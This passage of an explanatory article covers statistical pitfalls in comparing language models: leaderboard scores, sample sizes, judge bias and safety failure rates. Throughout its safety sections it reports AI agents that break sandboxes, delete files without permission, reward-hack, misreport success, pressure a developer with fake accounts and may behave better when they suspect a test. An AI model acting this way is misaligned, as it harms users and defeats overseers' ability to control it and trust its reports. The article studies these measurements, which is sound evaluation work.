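The evaluator calculates this weighted average for every model and puts the results into the formula for $\tau_j$. If the chance of choosing model $j$ never changes, the weights cancel and the weighted average is just the plain average of that model's sessions. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, calculates the signals separately before averaging them, and reports 95% intervals.

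Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Adding a fourth model that completes 80% raises the average to 65%, and the original three drop to +5, −5 and −15. The differences between them stay the same, so these differences are safer to quote than any one model's net improvement.

On August 13, 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at its high setting first with +12.19%, Claude Fable 5 second with +12.01% and Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting third with +11.95%. The data covered 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models, or about 37,000 per model. Even if every session had produced a clear success or failure, a difference between two models on one such signal would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The top three were within 0.24 points of each other, so they were probably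 too close to separate.

On a later Arena list, from the second half of October or after, Claude Opus 5.5 scored +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra +15.15%, both at their maximum settings. The cheapest model on the list, GPT-6 Luna at its low setting, scored −4.80%. Opus 5.5's 5.2-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is meaningful within that list. Comparing its 20.35% with the 12.19% from August is much less meaningful, because the average model had changed and Arena had redefined two of the signals.

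### What random assignment does and doesn't fix

Net improvement is an absolute difference, which critics of the win ratio want, and it doesn't require users to compare two answers. But most of its signals record only success or failure. A task counts as a success if praise outnumbers complaints, whether the user was mildly pleased or saved a week's work. Net improvement therefore mostly measures how much more often sessions go well with a particular model, rather than how much better they go.

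Random assignment makes the sessions comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if the score uses only sessions where something went wrong, as Arena's original measure of recovery from failed commands did. If one model fails only on very difficult commands and another also fails on easy ones, the better model has to recover from harder problems on average and gets no credit for the failures it avoided.

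Arena has changed both affected signals. Since September 30, the steerability score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, not only those after a correction. Under the old rule, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Since October 12, the measure for commands has counted failures per command, so a session without failures counts in the model's favour. Arena also replaced its simple rules for detecting failures with a language-model judge, whose errors can now affect this score too.

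Some selection remains because users choose whether to mark a task as done, and they may do so more often when they are very happy or very annoyed. According to Arena's help pages, the system may also switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients change treatments, so researchers usually count each patient in the group they started in. Otherwise, a treatment could look better because the patients it wasn't helping had left.

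### What a point on the Agent Arena Index means

In November 2026, Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index, which shows results in points. The index is based on net improvement over an average model and gives equal weight to four signals: task completion, praise versus complaints, steerability and reliability with commands (Arena, 2026, help pages). Calls to nonexistent tools are no longer one of the signals. A separate Alignment Index covers failures such as unauthorised actions.

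A point on the Agent Arena Index is a step on a scale of average performance across the four signals, relative to the other models. On the Elo scale, a lead of 107 points would mean winning 65% of comparisons, but that conversion doesn't apply here because the index doesn't come from head-to-head comparisons. The help pages don't give a conversion from points to completed tasks, so readers can tell which model has the higher combined score but not how many more tasks it would complete.

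Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows why the size of a lead matters. On November 22, it covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall, but the top three models on task completion were within 12 points of each other.

| Model, at its maximum setting | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
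| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

If the index is a plain average of the four signals' points, Fable 5.2 must lead Opus 5.5 by an average of about 141 points on the other three signals, because (4 × 107 − 4)/3 ≈ 141. Its overall lead then comes almost entirely from happier users, fewer or better-handled corrections and more reliable commands. A developer who works with an agent all day might value these advantages highly. A firm that cares only about finished tasks would see little difference between the two models, except that one costs nearly four times as much per task.

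An equal-weighted average is therefore also a value judgment about how much each signal matters. Publishing the signals separately, as Arena does, lets readers apply their own weights. Clinical trial researchers dealt with the same problem by reporting wins for each outcome.

### How many prompts a lead requires

A benchmark may be too small to detect the difference it reports. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes a simple check for this, the resolution ratio. It divides the number of prompts in the benchmark, $N$, by the number needed to detect a difference of the observed size, $N^*$:

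$$q = \frac{N}{N^*}, \qquad N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

$\delta$ is the average difference between the two models, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% false-positive rate, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. If $q$ is below 1, the benchmark is too small by this standard.

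For the mean difference in the 60/40 example, $\delta$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 2.45, so the evaluator needs 48 prompts and $q$ is about 2.1. To apply the formula to wins, the evaluator can score a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Then $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.98, so the evaluator needs 189 prompts and $q$ is 0.53. The 100 prompts are therefore more than enough to detect B's lead in average score, but about half the number needed to detect A's lead in wins.

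A barely significant result always has a resolution ratio of about one-half. If the true lead were exactly at the significance threshold, the observed lead would fall below it by chance in about half of repeat evaluations. Raising the chance of a significant result to 80% takes about twice as many comparisons. For example, the 2-point Elo lead from early September would require about 237,000 votes instead of 116,000.

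Kotawala compared Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, and found a difference of 0.46 percentage points over 10,042 questions. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact test gave 0.054, so only the first result was significant at the 5% level. The resolution ratio was about one-half.

This was one of 40 comparisons among five small open models on four benchmarks, and 11 of the 40 were unresolved. All seven differences of up to 2 percentage points were unresolved, and all 23 differences above 5 points were resolved. Kotawala also compared models next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved.

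These counts treat questions as independent, but the same model often does better on many questions within a subject. When Kotawala allowed for this, the number of unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro rose from four to six. The clearest example was the fourth and fifth models, which were 6.6 percentage points apart. Detecting that difference would take 432 questions if they were independent, but because a few subjects accounted for most of the difference, it would take 13,621, more than the whole benchmark contains. In such cases, results by subject would be more useful than a single overall difference.

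Repeated checking also means that declaring a winner requires stronger evidence. If a leaderboard updates continuously and someone announces a winner as soon as the difference becomes significant, a false lead is more likely to appear by chance. With a threshold that stays valid however often someone checks, five of the nine pairs were unresolved, before any adjustment for subjects.

For a single pair of models, the resolution ratio $q$ adds no information to the p-value from a significance test. Kotawala acknowledges this but defends the ratio as easier to interpret. A ratio of at least 1 is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.005 or less, so requiring one amounts to a stricter significance test. A ratio below 1 doesn't show that the two models are equal. The formula works for any score, but Kotawala tested it on real benchmarks only with right-or-wrong answers, not with preference votes.

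Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, since both models tend to get the same ones right. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, this paired design typically needed less than half as many questions as a formula for separate samples gave. But evaluators who adapt a calculator for separate samples can end up with too few questions. If the models' accuracies are 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the comparison needs 1,028 questions. Multiplying the output of several popular calculators by one minus the correlation gives only 515, because their output accounts for the variance of one model, while the variance of a difference depends on both.

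Small subsets are where these limits are most severe. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark that tests how systems route requests in twelve languages, includes a formula for the smallest difference it can detect. If two systems get different results on a share $d$ of $n$ items, that difference is

$$3.42\sqrt{d/n}$$

for an 80% chance of detection and a stricter 1% false-positive rate. With all 322 items and 25% disagreement, this is 9.5 percentage points. For a single language, with about 26 items, it is 34 points. The paper therefore doesn't rank systems within each language. Many leaderboards do publish rankings for small categories, and the same formula can help readers decide which of them to ignore.

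### Including the judge in the calculation

None of these sample sizes accounts for a judge that systematically favours one model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a framework that estimates the judge's bias and the difference between models together. *LLM judges on trial* explains the framework, which uses generalised linear models, a family of regressions that can handle outcomes such as wins, grades and counts.

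For pairwise verdicts, a simple version could be

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{1 - P(\text{A wins})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

where $x$ is 0 for a human judge and 1 for a language model. If $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.2, A wins 55% of the comparisons judged by people and 60% of those judged by the language model. The effect size to report is the 55%, and $\beta_1$ measures how much the language-model judge exaggerates A's lead. Further terms could account for the length of the answers or for a judge that comes from the same family as one of the models.

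The framework can also handle ordered grades, such as "slightly better" and "much better", without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For counts, such as the number of mistakes in an answer, a suitable regression gives a ratio. An evaluator could then report that A makes 30% fewer mistakes than B, which most readers would understand more easily than a difference in log-odds.

AISI uses the Bayesian form of these models, which gives a probability for every possible size of effect. This is convenient when the evaluator has already chosen the smallest difference worth acting on, such as a true win rate of 55%. If all win rates were equally likely before the evaluation, 60 wins in 100 comparisons would mean a 98% chance that A's true win rate is above 50% and an 84% chance that it is above 55%.

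The regression can't identify a bias that the evaluator didn't include. It also needs some human verdicts to separate the judge's preference for A from a real advantage. Using one $\beta_1$ for every model on a leaderboard relies on the same assumption that led to false leads when Fiedler applied shared corrections. Estimating a separate bias for each model is safer but requires more human verdicts.

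### A minimal report of one comparison

A useful report of a pairwise comparison can fit in a short table. This one covers the 60/40 example.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Data | One answer from each model to the same 100 prompts |
| Judge | One grader on a 10-point scale, with no second grader |
| Verdicts | A better on 60, B better on 40, no ties |
| Average margin of each model's wins | A: 1 point; B: 4 points |
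| A's win rate | 60% (95% interval 50.2% to 69.1%) |
| Mean difference | B ahead by 1.0 point (95% interval 0.5 to 1.5) |
| Resolution ratio | 0.53 for the win rate, 2.1 for the mean difference |

The evaluator could write: "A won more often, but only by a small margin each time. B won by much larger margins, so it scored 1 point higher on average. We need more prompts to confirm that A wins more than half the time."

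Grading another 100 prompts would help establish how often A wins. But B's lead in average score depends on whether a 4-point win is really worth much more than a 1-point win, and more prompts from the same grader can't settle that. It would be more informative to have a second person grade a few of B's largest wins, or to measure how long the weaker answers take to fix.

If there is room for only two rows, the evaluator should keep the verdicts and the average margins, because readers can calculate the win rate, net win share, win ratio and mean difference from them.

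## What close calls do to safety comparisons

Most prompts give a model no chance to do harm, and current models usually answer even the risky ones safely. Almost every comparison in a pairwise safety test is therefore a close call, which judges decide for reasons other than safety.

### A model that wins more often and fails nine times as often

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the judge always prefers a harmless answer to a harmful one.

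| Prompts | Answers | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | Both harmless | 545 | 445 |
| 9 | Only A's is harmful | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | Only B's is harmful | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Total | 546 | 454 |

A wins 54.6% of the comparisons, a lead of about 32 Elo points. But 0.9% of A's answers are harmful, nine times B's 0.1%.

The ten prompts with a harmful answer are too few to change the win rate much, even though the judge made no mistake about safety. A's win rate would be 54.5% if A had failed on all ten and 55.5% if B had, a difference of 7 Elo points. A larger test wouldn't help, because A's win rate would still be about 54.6% on 100,000 prompts of the same kind.

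A probably gives harmful answers more often than B, but the estimate that it does so nine times as often is very uncertain. An exact test on the 9-to-1 split gives a p-value of 2.1%. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, but the interval for the ratio runs from 1.2 to about 390. The difference is still likely to matter for a large service. If these prompts were typical of a service that answers a million requests a day, then at the observed rates A would give about 9,000 harmful answers a day and B about 1,000.

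Asking the judge to consider only harm, and allowing ties, would at least put the right model ahead. A would have 1 win, 9 losses and 990 ties. B would lead by 3 Elo points if ties count as half-wins, or by 382 if they are left out. You can't tell from either lead how often each model fails, because the 990 ties would look the same if both answers had been harmful every time.

### A win doesn't make an answer acceptable

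When two models both explain how to build a weapon, the one with the vaguer instructions wins on harmlessness. A model could win every comparison this way and still answer every prompt unsafely, because pairwise comparisons measure which answer is safer, not whether either is safe enough.

Researchers have used harmlessness comparisons since before ChatGPT, and some added a pass mark early on. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Crowdworkers then compared 24 versions of the models, and the team calculated separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

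In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies for being harmless. For *Constitutional AI*, the team told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older models' harmlessness scores then came out much closer together than before, and the team suspected the new instruction was the reason. The team also trained a model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, a score that doesn't depend on which other model is in the comparison.

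*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) built a pass mark into the training itself. Annotators said which of two answers was more harmful, and also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The team fitted a cost $C$ to every answer by minimizing

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, and $s$ is +1 for an answer annotators called harmful and −1 for one they called harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which does not fix the zero point. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so the sign of the cost, unlike that of an Elo score, indicates whether an answer is harmful.

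The results show how much the second kind of label adds. According to human evaluators, the final model gained 238 Elo points on harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, the model it started from, so it would win about 80% of comparisons between the two. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. From the 238 points alone, a reader couldn't have told this apart from a case in which both models were always harmless and one was more polite.

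### Judges who react to tone

The judge in the example never preferred a harmful answer. Real judges may give safety less weight, as *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) argued. In that study, language-model judges graded answers to Arena-Hard's prompts overall and on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, models' style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety.

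Close calls may explain part of the gap. The judges gave most models nearly identical safety scores, so safety can't account for much of the variation in overall scores. The same judge also gave both the style score and the overall score, so a judge who liked an answer may have given it a higher style score too.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The team damaged the best-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The team didn't try making the answers dangerous, so this is evidence about factual errors and only indirect evidence about safety. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024. But a wrong fact can be the harmful part of an answer, as in medical advice, and a judge that barely penalizes factual errors would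 miss that harm.

Human voters have a similar weakness, because checking facts takes time. In July 2026, Arena published a check of more than 2 million claims that models made in real battles. Search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, and by their estimates about 87% of the claims in text battles were true. A model's factuality was only weakly correlated with how much voters liked it, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight.

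Arena now offers a leaderboard that combines human votes with factuality, which gets 25% of the weight by default. For each battle, it converts the difference between the two answers' average truth probabilities into a soft outcome, so a larger gap counts as a stronger win. An answer without checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, but human votes keep models from gaining much by saying nothing.

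The same approach could work for safety, since it measures a defect directly instead of relying on voters to notice it. But an average over claims ignores how much each one matters. An answer with 19 true claims and one fatal error about a drug dose would score 95%, while an answer with eight true claims and two wrong dates would score 80%.

Language models may also favour their own answers when they judge. Arena reported in September 2026 that they choose them 70% more often than people do. If people would choose a model's answer on 30% of the 990 harmless prompts, the same model judging with that bias would choose it on about 51%. That adds more than 200 wins, while harmful answers determine the result of ten comparisons in the example.

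### Failure rates get ranked too

Several public trackers avoid these problems by counting each model's own failures. But they usually present the results as rankings, which again hide the size of the differences.

Arena introduced its Alignment Index in October 2026, using 90,000 sessions in which agents built on 27 models worked for real users. The index covers failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that were never run. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. For a model that failed in 1% of its sessions, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7% to 1.4%. Two models with observed failure rates of 1.0% and 1.2% would therefore get different ranks, even though the data wouldn't show that their true rates differ.

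Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, shows a wider range. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task by cheating. The benchmark tests 20 models on 25 scenarios each, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gray Swan repeats every variant of a scenario five times. Reward hacking rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

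The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is obvious without a significance test, but the ranks in between are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, only three more in a thousand than Astra. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%. The two may still behave differently, because the published rate is an average over scenarios. A model gets 4% if it cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A company would probably find the first model easier to work around.

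The two trackers also disagree about Grok 4.7. Arena named it among the highest-scoring models on the Alignment Index, while Gray Swan found that it cheated in 50.9% of runs, the second-worst rate. Both results could be right. Gray Swan writes its own scenarios to measure cheating, while many tasks from Arena's users may offer no tempting shortcut. The two also count different things as failures. A "safest model" headline based on either tracker would leave out these differences.

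A model can also get a low failure rate by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is fairer to useful models, but any combined score has to set how much each ability counts relative to the other. If an index simply averaged the two rates, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 89.5. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 89% of harmless ones would get the same score, even though it complies with ten times as many harmful requests.

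### Risk differences and risk ratios

Anthropic's tests of its own models show how a ranking can mislead. Researchers put each model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5 in 39%. Ranking the models first, second and third would make the two gaps look equal, although the first is 0.2 percentage points and the second is about 36.

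An evaluator can describe each step by subtracting one failure rate from the other (the risk difference) or by dividing one by the other (the risk ratio). The table's last column estimates how many independent runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Risk difference, in points | Risk ratio | Runs of each model needed |
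|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A in the 1,000-prompt example | 0.1% and 0.9% | 0.8 | 9.0 | 1,200 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, sandbox | 3.1% and 3.3% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 121,000 |
| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5, sandbox | 3.3% and 39% | 35.7 | 11.8 | about 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, cheating | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 16,400 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheating | 50.9% and 62.8% | 11.9 | 1.2 | 270 |

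The last two rows show that which gap is larger depends on how it is measured. The ratio is larger for Astra and Sol, but the difference is about forty times as large for Grok and Gemini.

The difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of sessions gives the number of extra failures. It is also the same size whether the evaluator counts failures or successes, while the ratio changes. In the 1,000-prompt example, A fails nine times as often as B, but B gives harmless answers only 1.008 times as often as A.

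When a test is much harsher than ordinary use, the ratio can carry over to ordinary use better than the difference does. Suppose only one real task in a hundred tempts an agent as strongly as Gray Swan's scenarios do, and agents never cheat on the rest. The 11.9-point difference would shrink to about 0.12 points, but the ratio would still be 1.2. The ratio carries over only if the temptations in the test resemble the real ones, so a careful report gives both failure rates, and readers can calculate either measure from them.

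The number of chances a model gets to fail also matters. On December 3, 2026, Arena published a leaderboard ranking 15 open-weight models by how often they carry out dangerous requests. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Arena chose 735 of these requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each five times in an offline sandbox. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

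Over five tries, the average share of requests that succeeded at least once rose to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rose to 68.3%. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of succeeding on every try, MiniMax's figure would have been about 95%. The model must therefore comply with some requests almost every time and reliably refuse others. The 68.3% figure applies to an attacker who can try again, while the 44.2% figure is more relevant to a developer worried about a single careless request.

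In 29.5% of cases, the model refused too late, after it had taken an action. A judge who read only the final message would count those cases as safe.

### How bad a failure is

Failure rates usually count every failure equally. Faisal describes a Gray Swan run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The cheating rate counts this the same as a shortcut that hurts nobody.

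Several datasets grade severity. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor to the Safe RLHF data, labels harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe, in 19 categories of harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) grades how much an answer would help someone who made a forbidden request. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a judge rates the answer's specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5, the score is

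$$(1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A vague, implausible answer scores 0 even if the model didn't refuse. Souly and colleagues scored answers this way because earlier tests had counted such answers as successful attacks, which exaggerated how well many attacks worked. But the formula measures how useful an answer is, not how bad the consequences would be, so equally detailed instructions for a petty fraud and for a bomb get the same score.

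To combine severity grades into one number, the evaluator has to give each grade a weight. Suppose A's nine failures in the 1,000-prompt example are minor and B's one failure is severe. If a severe failure counts as three minor ones, A's total is 9 and B's is 3. If it counts as ten, B's total is 10 and B looks worse. As with "slightly better" and "much better", the evaluator can't tell from the grades alone which weight is right.

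Real reports show how much the choice can matter. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. A language model sorted all but 27 into four levels of harm. The last two columns show each level's share of the total harm under two invented sets of weights.

| Level | Incidents | Share of harm, weights 0, 1, 2, 3 | Share of harm, weights 0, 1, 10, 100 |
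|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible, no real damage | 1,468 | 0% | 0% |
| Minor, recoverable loss | 1,373 | 46% | 7% |
| Significant, real cost to recover | 618 | 42% | 31% |
| Severe, irreversible or critical | 121 | 12% | 62% |

With the first weights, a developer should mostly work on small annoyances, while with the second, 121 incidents matter more than all the others together. Using weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 means treating three recoverable losses as equal to one irreversible loss, which few people would accept, even though these weights may look neutral.

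One scale may not be enough, because an agent that openly deletes a database and one that hides a small mistake are bad in different ways. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and on deception. Twenty-five involve both. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly warns that people use "misalignment" for behaviours that differ in both seriousness and purpose.

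Publishing a separate failure rate for each severity level avoids the need for weights. An evaluator could also compare models on severe failures first and use minor ones only to break ties, as the heart-drug trials did with deaths and hospital stays. But severe failures are rare, so chance would often decide which model ranks as safer. B would rank as more dangerous because of a single severe failure, and a second test might not find any.

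Minor failures may be worth counting even if only severe ones matter. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. InternetUA mentions supporting evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Frequent small failures could therefore be a useful early signal, although nobody knows how many of them predict a large one.

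### Failures that nobody finds

A failure rate is only as accurate as the method for detecting failures. NIST, the US standards agency, used a language-model tool to search old test transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported. The tool could still have missed some cases, so NIST describes its figures as detections by the current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

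Detection errors can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose A misbehaves in 1% of sessions and B in 0.5%, and a detector catches 80% of the bad sessions but also flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag about 1.8% of A's sessions and 1.4% of B's. A misbehaves twice as often as B, but the reported ratio is only 1.3. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false alarm rate is low, so it is important to have people check the flagged sessions.

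Another solution is to design tests in which cheating is easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can tell whether the agent used one. This avoids relying on people or language models to spot the cheating, both of which Efroni considers potentially unreliable. The method can't count shortcuts that nobody planted.

The most serious failures may be too rare to appear in a comparison of two models. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real outside systems. That is about one in 47,000, so a test of 1,000 similar runs would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed.

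A model with no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, the usual 95% upper limit. If two models both have clean records, the test shows that neither fails often, but not which one fails less. Less extreme failures are easier to study. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them, or roughly 170 sessions.

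### Why pairwise safety tests are still useful

These difficulties with failure rates are a good reason to keep comparing answers directly. A developer about to release a new version may have only a few days to check whether it has become less safe. If the old version fails on 0.1% of prompts and the new one on 0.2%, detecting the change by counting failures would take about 23,500 prompts, assuming the two never fail on the same prompt. Detecting that judges prefer the old version's answers 55% of the time would take about 780 prompts.

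Comparing the two versions' answers takes much less data than counting failures because every prompt contributes information. On 200 risky prompts, both versions might avoid any outright failure, so both failure rates would be zero. But if judges find the new version's answers less careful on 120 of the 200, the 95% interval for that share is 53% to 67%, and the developer has a warning before any answer fails outright.

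Comparisons also work when nobody can define a failure in advance. It is hard to define exactly when a reply to someone in distress becomes too cold, or when encouragement becomes manipulation. But people can often say which of two replies handles the situation worse, and developers can study the losing replies to write a definition. If evaluators had to start with a definition, they would count only the failures they had already thought of.

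This defence is strongest when the prompts are risky and the judge compares only safety. Neither is true in the 1,000-prompt example, and a developer replacing B with A would see a 54.6% win rate and conclude that the new model was better. Asking the judge to mark each answer as acceptable or not, as the Safe RLHF annotators did, would have revealed the nine failures with little extra work.

### When models suspect a test

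All these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Current models often suspect they are being tested, and if a model behaves better when it suspects this, its measured failure rate will be misleadingly low.

Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test scenarios and never fails in those. If it fails in a share $f$ of the others, the evaluator observes

$$\text{observed failure rate} = (1 - a)\,f$$

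Suppose that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would both fail in 39% of the scenarios they took to be real, matching Mythos 5's failure rate. Recognising 92.1% of the tests would lower the observed rate to 3.1%, and recognising 91.5% would lower it to 3.3%. A difference of about half a percentage point in how often they noticed the test would then explain the whole gap between them, even if they were equally safe in real use.

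There is no evidence that this happened, but recognition on that scale is plausible. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model acted on the possibility. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of harmful behaviour on models from six developers that summer, and couldn't rule out that some had recognised the simulations in ways too subtle for the researchers to detect.

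Even the large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors can be disputed on these grounds. In an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both AISI and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or a greater awareness of being tested. More runs of the same test can't show which, though sessions with real users, like those behind the Alignment Index, give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested.
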